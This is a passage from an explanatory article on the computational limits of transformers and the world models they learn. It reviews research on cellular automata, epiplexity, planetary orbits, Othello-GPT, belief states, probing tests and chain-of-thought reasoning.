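| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network | No known method | No |

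State-space models belong with transformers here, even though they update a state from token to token as recurrent networks do. In the standard designs the update is linear, so a computer can combine many updates in advance. A recurrent network with 96 layers needs 96n consecutive steps to read n tokens, whereas a state-space model or a transformer with 96 layers needs about 96. Diffusion models start with noise and refine it into an answer over many rounds, but Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proved that even infinitely many rounds don't take a diffusion model out of TC⁰ if the output has a fixed size and the model is well trained.

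A "yes" in the last column assumes that the number of steps can grow with the problem size. A transformer that always writes the same number of intermediate tokens is limited to a constant number of passes. The table also covers only what trained models can compute. The researchers looked for similar theorems about training but found none and could not prove their own.

They acknowledge two limitations that matter for cellular automata. A problem may be inherently serial in general even though a parallel method solves most of the cases that come up in practice, and a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is accurate enough. A transformer trained on ordinary rows could benefit from both, because its training data will contain few encoded Turing machines and next-token prediction rewards it for assigning good probabilities even where it can't be certain. So experiments are needed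 to find out how well a fixed-depth model predicts a typical row.

### Four steps can be too many

In practice, transformers may fail after very few steps. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) used rows of 20 cells, where each cell depends on five cells in the previous row. About 4.3 billion such rules are possible. The model received ten consecutive rows and had to predict a later one. The test rules never appeared in training, so the model had to infer the rule from the ten rows and then apply it.

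A four-layer transformer got the next row right 95 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 40 percent when it had to skip one row and predict the second, and to below 25 percent for the third and fourth rows. Widening the model hardly helped. Adding layers improved predictions of the third row, up to a depth of about 12, but predictions of the fourth remained poor even with 16 layers. Training the model to predict all four rows at once made little difference, but training it to write the rows out token by token raised accuracy above 90 percent for all four.

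The model learned to infer an unfamiliar rule and apply it once, but it did not learn to chain the updates. Neither P-completeness nor the depth limit explains this failure. The researchers estimate that four layers could in principle represent two or three successive updates, so 16 layers should be enough for four updates.

The task is easier if the rule never changes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) trained a transformer to predict the row eight steps ahead under Rule 30, a chaotic automaton, and its error fell to the theoretical minimum. Each cell eight steps ahead depends on at most 17 starting cells, which have 131,072 possible combinations, so even a lookup table would be manageable. After 32 steps on a row of 64 cells whose ends are joined, a cell can depend on all 64 starting cells, and a table would need 2⁶⁴ entries.

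### Measuring what a limited model can learn

To study longer predictions, Finzi and colleagues separated two reasons why data can need a long description. Some of the data may follow complicated patterns that a model can learn, and some may look random to the model even if a simple rule produced it. How much of the data falls into each group depends on how much computation the model can do.

Their definition starts from a two-part code. To send someone a dataset, one can first send a program that predicts it and then the corrections that the program's predictions require. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the total length:

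|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data X, and E denotes an average over the possible data. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits. The two parts of the shortest code then have names:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program, and so the amount of structure it contains.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the number of bits that remain unpredictable.

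The time limit can change a dataset's epiplexity. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has 10,000 bits. A 100-bit program can predict it perfectly by simulating the process that produced it. A 2,000-bit program with rules of thumb takes much less time but leaves 5,000 bits unpredicted. The best program is the one with the smallest total of program length and unpredicted bits. If the time limit allows the simulation, the simulator is best, at 100 bits. Otherwise, the rules of thumb are best, at 7,000 bits. Epiplexity counts only the length of the best program, so it rises from 100 to 2,000 bits even though the data are the same.

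Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers trained transformers of many sizes. They measured how much information training puts into the weights, which is usually much less than the storage the weights take up. A rough estimate is the area between the training error curve and its final level. If the error never falls, the model has learned nothing; if it falls immediately, the model has learned something simple; and if it falls slowly over a long time, the model is absorbing a lot of information. For the cellular automata, the researchers used a stricter method. They trained one model on another's outputs and added up how far the two models' predictions differed during training.

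They gave transformers with one to nine layers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The three rules they compared gave very different results:

- Rule 15, which only shifts and flips the row, was easy. The error soon reached its minimum, with little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.
- Rule 30 was hopeless at this distance. The error did not fall, so the time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero.
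- Rule 54, which produces complicated but partly regular patterns, was in between. The error fell slowly and kept falling with more compute, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

These measurements cover only transformers, although the definition applies to programs in general. An ordinary program can calculate 48 steps of a 64-cell row with 3,072 cell updates, far fewer operations than even a small transformer uses to read the row. For that program, Rule 30 isn't random. The transformer lacks either a way to do those operations one after another or a training method that finds one. The researchers list the restriction to one architecture among their sources of error but think it unlikely to change the overall picture. That is reasonable for comparing the three rules as a transformer learns them, but "time-bounded" is a slightly misleading name for a limit that has more to do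 with the order of the operations than with their number.

### Sixty-four steps of Rule 54

The most informative experiment here compares two ways of predicting Rule 54. Both start with a row of 64 cells and predict the row 64 steps later. A direct model predicts the final row immediately. A stepwise model writes out intermediate rows, using each to predict the next. Finzi and colleagues call the stepwise models "looped", but these models don't repeat layers within a pass, and their method is closer to a chain of thought.

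The researchers trained models with 1 to 32 layers and vectors of 16 to 128 numbers. They tried writing 2, 4, 8 or 16 rows, including the final one, and counted the extra computation and any errors in the intermediate rows against the stepwise models. Only the models that wrote 16 rows, one for every four steps, had an advantage over the direct models. With fewer rows, the drawbacks of writing them outweighed the benefit of slightly shorter jumps. This is consistent with how quickly the number of possible combinations of old cells grows with the length of the jump. In a jump of four steps, each new cell depends on nine old ones, which gives 512 combinations. A jump of eight steps gives 131,072, and a jump of 16 gives about 8.6 billion.

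With little compute, the direct models had the shorter total description, probably because the stepwise models couldn't yet carry the calculation through all 16 rows. As compute increased, the direct models gradually improved and their epiplexity rose, meaning they absorbed more information from the same eight-entry rule. At a certain amount of compute, the stepwise models suddenly overtook them. The shortest total description became much shorter, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. The stepwise models had probably learned the simple update and could now run it by brute force, which left them little else to learn.

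The direct models could not do that. Finzi and colleagues think these models instead learned about gliders, which are small patterns that keep their shape as they move across the row. If a glider moves one cell to the right at every step and meets nothing, it will be 64 cells further right after 64 steps, so a model can calculate its position with a single addition. When two gliders collide, the model also needs to have learned what the collision produces. A model that has learned to recognise many kinds of glider, along with their speeds and the results of their collisions, can predict much of the final row without computing the rows in between, though a list of all these facts is far longer than the rule itself.

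The researchers turned this idea into a definition of emergence that compares two observers, one with much less time than the other. Both need programs of about the same length to predict a single step. To predict many steps, the observer with less time needs a longer program, and the difference grows without limit as the row gets wider. The researchers have not proved that any particular automaton meets this definition, but they offer Rule 54 as experimental evidence that such processes exist.

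The evidence that the direct models learned more information as they improved is stronger than the evidence that they learned gliders. The curves show the increase, but not what the information was about. There is no test here of the models' internal vectors like the one Li and colleagues ran for permutations, so the models might have learned gliders, or many less meaningful regularities that also help.

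Even so, the direct models had to learn more than Rule 54 itself. The rule is only eight bits long, but they could not apply it 64 times in a row, so they had to learn a much larger body of facts about its consequences. One might have expected a fixed-depth model that can't run a process to learn a simplified version of it instead.

This extra knowledge is different from having learned the process. A stepwise model that has learned the four-step update can reach row 128 or row 1,000 by writing more rows. A direct model might predict other distances if it had learned the speeds of gliders, since it could multiply them by a different number of steps. It would fail if the regularities it learned applied only to the 64th row. The experiment tested only that distance, and the permutation models learned each length almost separately, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a direct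 model would work at others.

### Processes with little structure to find

Rule 30 limits this conclusion. Its table differs from Rule 54's in only two of the eight entries, and the models were given the same task with the same number of steps, but they learned essentially nothing. A model that can't run a process will learn extra structure only if the process leaves patterns that persist over many steps and that training can find. You can't tell whether it does from the length of the rule or the number of steps.

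A process can also lose nearly all information about where it started and still have structure in its results. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. The model had to predict the state after enough time for this growth to erase about 43 bits of information, more than the rounded starting state contained. Being given the starting state made almost no difference to its predictions. It learned the outcomes only in the weakest sense, as a rough distribution of the states the system tends to visit. But these states form a butterfly shape that is not obvious from the equations, and people usually need long simulations to discover it.

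Even with Rule 30, a model may have to learn more than the rule if part of the starting row is missing. In another experiment, the researchers ran Rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model, which left up to 32 possible starting rows. Generating the data only requires running the rule forwards, but to predict the result cell by cell, the model also has to work out the hidden cells from the part of the result it has already seen. The models reached the lowest possible error, and their epiplexity increased with the number of hidden cells. The compute they needed grew exponentially with that number, as it would if they were testing every possible starting row against the result. The additional structure therefore came from the missing information, and the models could acquire it only because four steps of Rule 30 are few enough to learn.

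Chess has a similar imbalance between rules and learned knowledge. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every line to the end, given an impossible amount of time. AlphaZero's network stores what it has learned about good positions and moves in tens of millions of parameters. Parameter count doesn't measure epiplexity, but the network is probably large for the same reason, since it has to replace a search that nobody can run.

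For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect more compute to keep revealing more structure, without the sudden drop they saw for Rule 54. That drop depended on a very short program that the stepwise models could find and run, and most natural data have no such program that models could find. When they compared web text, chess games and small images at the same compute budget, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random detail to the models, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

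## Planetary orbits: good predictions without the law

When a model fails to predict a distant row of a cellular automaton, lack of depth is always a possible reason. Predicting a planet's next position takes much less computation. Suppose the sun is at the origin, r is the planet's position now and r_previous its position at the last observation. Newton's law of gravitation then gives, to a good approximation,

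r_next = 2r − r_previous − (Δt)² GM r / |r|³,

where Δt is the time between observations, G the gravitational constant and M the sun's mass, which a model can estimate from earlier positions. That is a few dozen operations at most. The formula becomes inaccurate when the observations are far apart, but a model can then fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and work out how far along it the planet will be. A transformer that predicts orbits well but misses the law of gravitation has therefore not run out of depth.

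### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions either every week or every six months and turned them into tokens by sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. A 12-layer transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

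On solar systems it had never seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The researchers then tested whether the model could easily learn to predict forces. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on a small new dataset) using the orbits of our solar system and the true gravitational force at 1 percent of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A much simpler program, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar labelled points, did well, so there were enough labels for a learner that already had the right variables.

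In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the model's predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they applied the same search to the simpler program's predictions, it found the correct law all five times.

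Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas probably mean little, since a search limited to short formulas returns one even if none fits well. They are better evidence that the model's predictions follow no simple law than that the model uses five strange ones.

The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but a small planet's orbit gives almost no information about that mass, so the test could seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

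The researchers gave a similar task to three large language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other 440 positions were poor. Stronger models have since replaced all three, but even these three could have stated Newton's law if asked. The test measures whether a model applies the law unprompted, which requires more than having it stored in its weights.

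### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's state, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. The probe checks whether a model tends to generalise according to the state that the generator uses.

It is easiest to follow in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it encloses. A transcript lists only the squares played, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The probe then works like this:

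1. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. The fine-tuned copy labels a fixed set of other sequences.
4. The researchers repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. For each pair of sequences, they count how often the copies give both the same label.

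No label is correct for a board that was not among the 100 examples. But if the model generalises by board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, whichever it is, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. This gives two scores:

- respecting state = P(same label | same board)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

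The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A model needs to do well on both, since giving every sequence the same label would give a perfect score for respecting state.

For orbits, the state is six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity, and the two masses. The labels are random weighted sums of these numbers. The researchers measured how far apart the transformer's predictions were for different orbits, and compared these distances with those from a simple predictor that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

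The Othello scores are harder to interpret. The transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure the training did not help. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models to report which player had more discs, the earlier Othello training raised accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. The model had learned something useful about the board that the probe's random labels did not reveal.

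Part of the explanation is that different boards can allow exactly the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.62 at distinguishing boards that allow different moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of model to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got every legal move right. Next-move training rewards a model for representing the board only as far as the board affects the next move.

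### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the orbit model seemed to contain no information about force because fine-tuning had changed the model it was supposed to test. They repeated the experiment but kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's vectors. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data for our solar system contained only one star mass, and training on this narrow set had weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance.

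Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more before the test than it had. Internò and colleagues tested their models on a supernova simulation that the models had failed to learn. The linear probe's estimates of energy were off by 140 percent on average. After full fine-tuning, the error was only 18 percent, because the model had learned to estimate energy during the test.

The evidence that the orbit model has learned the law is weaker than the correlation suggests. Symbolic regression on the probe's readings gave 1/r² plus an extra term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. The model could also represent the distance for some other purpose, and a probe could then use it to estimate the force. Showing that the model uses force would require changing its internal representation of the force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes.

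In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that represented the force almost exactly. A transformer given coordinates as tokens starts with an unrelated vector for each of the 7,000 bins and must learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that in the model Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, so they gave their own models the coordinates as plain numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs, because without it small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away.

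These changes produced accurate orbits, but Newton's law appeared only after one more. The researchers varied how many earlier positions the model could see:

| Positions visible | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the model fits an ellipse and continues it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. It learned to compute something very close to the gravitational force only when the researchers limited it to two positions, which prevented it from fitting an ellipse. Newton's law was the worse method for this training task, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise and gave better predictions.

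In his blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares this with people who can catch a ball without knowing any mechanics. He suggests that more varied training would also make Newton's law worth learning, because ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion.

It is also somewhat unclear which process the original model should have learned. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets and calculated each trajectory with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any chosen time without computing a force to move it forward. A model that fits ellipses has therefore learned something close to what their program did. Newton's law explains why the ellipses occur and also covers orbits that aren't elliptical, such as those of three stars orbiting one another, but nothing in the training data required it.

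Other models trained on orbits have also learned Kepler's regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that the internal frequencies of a model trained on unlabelled trajectories follow Kepler's rule relating the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 (the exact value is −1.5). Readable force laws tend to come from networks with more physics built in. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), symbolic regression can recover such laws from networks where the messages passed between bodies represent forces.

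In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to next-token prediction and gave the transformer additional training goals. Having it also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the mean squared error over 128 generated steps from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun). However, the ordinary model's results varied enormously between training runs. Force remained difficult to predict even after fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit. The agreement between predicted and true force directions was 0.34 for the ordinary model and 0.54 for the best variant, where 1 is perfect. This comparison used only one pretraining run of each model.

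### Boards and beliefs that do appear inside

Models do sometimes contain the generator's states. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explains that it was trained only on lists of moves from random legal games, without board positions. In the most recent measurement, reported in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a linear probe on the model's sixth layer identified with 99.4 percent accuracy whether a square was empty, belonged to the player about to move or belonged to the opponent.

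That number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because many squares are easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probe with a baseline that places discs but never flips them. The probe closed 92 percent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the model must be tracking the flips.

The model also uses the board to predict moves. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers added vectors corresponding to flipping or removing a disc to the model's internal state at all eight layers, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that changing a single layer may not be enough, because a model may build its board gradually over several layers and use it at several too.

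The model's boards match the generator's, but it can't be updating them one move at a time, as the generator does, because it has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves. It has to work out much of each board from the list of moves in parallel, as transformers do with cup swaps. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis that found many separate rules of thumb inside Othello-GPT.

A second example comes from hidden Markov processes, which have a hidden state that changes at random and affects which symbol comes out. Suppose a machine has two states and, after each symbol, stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It prints A 80 percent of the time in state 1 and 20 percent of the time in state 2. An observer who starts out thinking both states equally likely and then sees an A should give state 1 a probability of 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that the machine will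 be in state 1 when it prints the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This running estimate is called a belief state, and it contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. Each belief about the current hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear projection of the transformer's last-layer vectors reproduced it.

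Later work looked for belief state geometry in large language models. According to *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), these models form it from the sequences in their input. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that results on purely artificial sequences don't show that models track beliefs in ordinary language, and sets up a more realistic test in which a Markov process controls a hidden variable in natural-looking text. The newest extension, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), applies the theory to several agents that exchange information.

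These successes are consistent with the orbit result, because in each case the model learned about as much of the generator's state as it needed for its predictions. A belief state is by definition the information needed for the best prediction, and legal moves in Othello depend heavily on which discs have flipped, but to predict an orbit the model needs only the ellipse.

### What each test can show

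Testing on longer runs is the easiest check, and it catches models that work only at the lengths they were trained on, as happened with permutations. But it misses shortcuts that are right at every length, such as the ellipse and the remainder trick for repeated doubling. A model that has learned the right rule can still fail the check, because small errors add up. The result may also depend on what researchers measure. In the study by Christou and colleagues, one variant had less than a third of another's position error, but its angular momentum drifted more.

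Testing a model from **new starting points** can reveal that it relies on a lookup table or a solution that works only for common inputs. This test can't distinguish a law from a shortcut that still holds at the new points. A more elongated orbit is still an ellipse, for example, so adding a third heavy body would test Newton's law better. Choosing such a test requires a good guess about the shortcut. When the process being modeled is itself a learner, researchers can also cut off the history it learned from.

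**Reading out intermediate states** shows that the information is present, provided that the probe isn't doing the calculation itself. The result also depends on how the states are described. Early linear probes for Othello classified discs as black or white and were less than 80 percent accurate, while probes for "mine" and "theirs" reach 99 percent. In Sudoku, according to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a transformer organises its information by rows, columns and boxes instead of by single cells.

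A model can also contain information that is of no use to it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a probe could read the correct belief from the language model OLMo-2-1B very accurately, but interventions on it failed, even when the researchers replaced the whole internal vector. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tested planners on block-stacking problems larger than those in training. Probes could still read from the planners' vectors which actions were possible, but the planners trained on random walks reached no goals.

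Changing those states gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether the output depends on them. It doesn't show how the model arrived at a state or whether it can carry out the next step. Researchers could learn more by changing a state partway through a run and letting the run continue. If a model doubles modulo 13, replacing an internal 6 with a 7 should change the continuation from 12, 11, 9 to 1, 2, 4. A model that gets this right for many replacements and many further steps has very probably learned the rule.

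**Fine-tuning on a related task** shows what a model can easily reuse. Of these tests, it is the closest to how people use pretrained models. However, the model may do badly because fine-tuning erased the knowledge, or well because fine-tuning supplied it. Comparing the result with those from an untrained copy and from a probe on the frozen weights helps distinguish these cases.

### Separating depth from incentive

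These tests don't show why a model failed to learn a process. It may have had too few layers, or its training may not have required it to learn the steps. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with a simple task.

Imagine 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of another box. The generator starts at one box, goes to the box named on its slip, and continues for k hops. It prints only the number of the last box. The model is given all the slips, the starting box and k, and must answer in one pass. Every example has new slips, so memorising earlier answers doesn't help.

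The slips can be orderly or scrambled. With orderly slips, the generator always moves the same number of boxes ahead, for example 7, going back to 1 after 64. Five hops from box 10 then lead to box 10 + 5 × 7 = 45, and a model can calculate this without visiting the boxes in between. This formula corresponds to the ellipse in the orbit example. Scrambled slips form a random loop through all 64 boxes and have no such formula.

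The researchers train models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hops. They train one set of models only on orderly slips and another only on scrambled ones. They then test all the models on new scrambled slips, where guessing is right less than 2 percent of the time, and plot the accuracy on a grid with hops along the bottom and layers up the side.

If depth is the limit, the models trained on scrambled slips will do well up to some number of hops and then fall to chance. That number will be higher for deeper models. It might rise by one hop per added layer, or much faster if the models learn to combine hops as they combine swaps. More training data will not raise it much.

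If incentive is the problem, models trained on orderly slips will be nearly perfect on orderly slips at every depth. On scrambled slips they will fail after a hop or two regardless of depth, so 32 layers will do no better than 4. Mixing some scrambled slips into the training data should then fix the failure without adding layers, at least for numbers of hops that the depth allows.

A third possibility is that the model has enough layers and a reason to learn the rule, but still doesn't learn it in training. This may have happened to the 16-layer models in *Beyond Memorization* that could not apply a cellular-automaton rule four times. Researchers can check by also training the model to predict the intermediate boxes, without feeding the answers back in. This gives training more guidance but adds no serial steps.

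| Reason for failure | Add layers | Add scrambled slips | Add intermediate boxes as training goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little depth | Helps | No effect | Little effect |
| Too little incentive | No effect | Helps | May help |
| Training doesn't find the rule | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

Deeper models also have more weights, so the comparison should include shallow models wide enough to have the same number. Each square also needs several training runs, since a single unlucky run can be mistaken for a limit on depth.

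In the orbit experiments, the number of visible positions had much the same effect as the choice of slips. Reducing it from 100 to 2 removed the advantage of fitting an ellipse, and the force appeared in the model. A version that also tests depth could use three heavy bodies, with the generator computing their motion in small steps and printing only every k-th position. For k = 1, the model could easily apply Newton's law. For k = 1,000, a 12-layer model would have no ellipse to fall back on and would have to find another shortcut or fail.

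## Adding steps: written reasoning and repeated layers

A model with too few layers for a process can still take more serial steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, or by running the same layers several times before it writes anything. Long multiplication works well for comparing the two because most people know the written method and its steps are easy to count.

### Multiplying 47 by 86

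To multiply 47 by 86, the school method starts with four single-digit products: 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and 4 × 8 = 32. Together they take one serial step, because none depends on another. The next step adds the products in each column, which gives 42 units, 24 + 56 = 80 tens and 32 hundreds. Carrying 4 from the units leaves 2 there and makes 84 tens. Carrying 8 from the tens leaves 4 there and makes 40 hundreds. Carrying 4 from the hundreds leaves 0 there and puts 4 in the thousands. The answer is 4,042, and the longest chain has five steps, three of them carries.

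For two numbers of n digits each, the same count gives

steps = 1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + (2n − 1),

because a column has up to n products to add in pairs and the answer has up to 2n digits. Two 20-digit numbers need 1 + 5 + 39 = 45 steps. A person with a pencil takes far more, since they work out the 400 digit products one at a time.

A model with 100 layers of two sublayers each has room for 45 steps in a single forward pass. Longer numbers don't fundamentally require more depth either, because multiplication is in TC⁰, which means that circuits of constant depth can add up all the products and settle all the carries in parallel. So if a large model can't multiply two 20-digit numbers at once, its training probably didn't find a method. A method is harder to find because models write the leading digit first, while carries start from the last digit. In 4,042, for example, the leading digit would be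 3 without the carry from the tens, so the first pass has to account for carries that a person reaches last.

The model can write out every product, total and carry as it works. Each pass then needs only a small operation such as 32 + 8, and the same few operations work for numbers of any length, but the length of the text grows with the square of the number of digits.

A looped model could work on all the columns at once. In each loop, every column keeps its last digit and passes the rest to the column on its left:

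| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column totals | 0 | 32 | 80 | 42 |
| After loop 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| After loop 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

No column now has more than 9, so the model can stop. It needed two loops where the school method needed three carries. Other totals need more loops. If the columns have 9, 9, 9 and 10, the carry moves only one place per loop, so a model that always stopped after two loops would get the answer wrong.

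### How much T written steps add

Theorists have shown that how much a fixed-depth transformer gains from written steps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input length n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In the proof, the transformer writes one token per gate. It uses attention to read the earlier values that feed into the next gate, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result. Each pass handles only one gate, so the circuit's depth no longer matters.

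The circuit may be a different one for every input length, though, so this theorem doesn't promise one set of weights that works at all lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for Turing machines, which do follow the same rules at every length. A transformer can carry out t steps of such a machine by writing t tokens. The two papers together give this picture:

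| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | No known problem that it couldn't solve without them |
| About n | Everything that a finite automaton can, including five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Tracking five cups through 1,000 swaps illustrates the result for n steps. The model writes the order of the cups after each swap, and on each pass it looks up one entry in the automaton's table.

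A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can test every possible text at the same time. Suppose a model that always picks its most probable token writes ten steps, each a 0 or a 1, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts. For each text, the circuit checks whether the model would have written every token after the ones before it. Only one text passes, and its last token is the answer. If the number of steps grows like log n, the number of possible texts grows only polynomially, so a circuit of constant depth and reasonable size can still test them all. With a thousand steps there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is too many for such a circuit to test.

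The proofs make several assumptions. Li, Liu and colleagues give the model's numbers a fixed number of bits, as in real models, but the length of its vectors must grow like log n. With a fixed number of bits, a single pass is even weaker than TC⁰, because it cannot count. Merrill and Sabharwal allow precision to grow with the logarithm of the total text length. Their construction also spreads attention equally over the best-matching positions and ignores all others, prevents a position from attending to itself, and uses slightly more flexible normalisation than standard models. The results about what written steps cannot do hold without the last two changes.

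None of this shows that training produces such weights. Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether it does on small transformers, with plenty of artificial data. The tasks were adding numbers and keeping the remainder, composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly while keeping the remainder, and evaluating logic circuits. Without written steps, the models needed many layers for the last three tasks or failed altogether, but a few layers were enough when the models wrote out the steps.

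### Older language models with and without working

For models trained on ordinary text, Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared the two conditions on three open models from 2024. In one condition, the model had to answer directly and could write at most 32 tokens, or 64 for harder mathematics. In the other, it reasoned step by step in up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without working and then with it, for 800 questions from each benchmark:

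| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

Kurtulush had predicted that written working would help with mathematics and might do harm on questions of knowledge. It helped enormously with mathematics, and no harm appeared on the knowledge questions. The small gain on MMLU may also be mostly mathematics, since an earlier study that Kurtulush cites traced 95 percent of the MMLU gain from written working to questions with an equals sign in the question or answer.

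The advantage also grew with the number of steps in a problem. On GSM8K problems with two or three calculations, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 53.8 percent without written working and 94.8 percent with it. With four to six calculations, the figures were 18.0 and 91.5 percent. Only 14 problems had seven or more, and the model solved one without written working and 13 with it. The gap stayed about as large when the problems had new names and numbers, so memorised answers can't explain it.

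Kurtulush reads this as a sign that the problems need more serial steps than fit into a pass. That is probably part of the explanation, but the model has 64 layers, which ought to be enough for six small calculations in a row. It also failed nearly half of the problems that need only one calculation. Kurtulush classifies the mathematics benchmarks as P-complete, but strictly the term applies only to problems that can grow without limit, and GSM8K problems have two to eight steps. The one relevant theorem that needs no unproven conjecture, from Chen, Peng and Wu, doesn't explain the errors either, because by Kurtulush's calculation it guarantees failure for Qwen-2.5-7B only on inputs of about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

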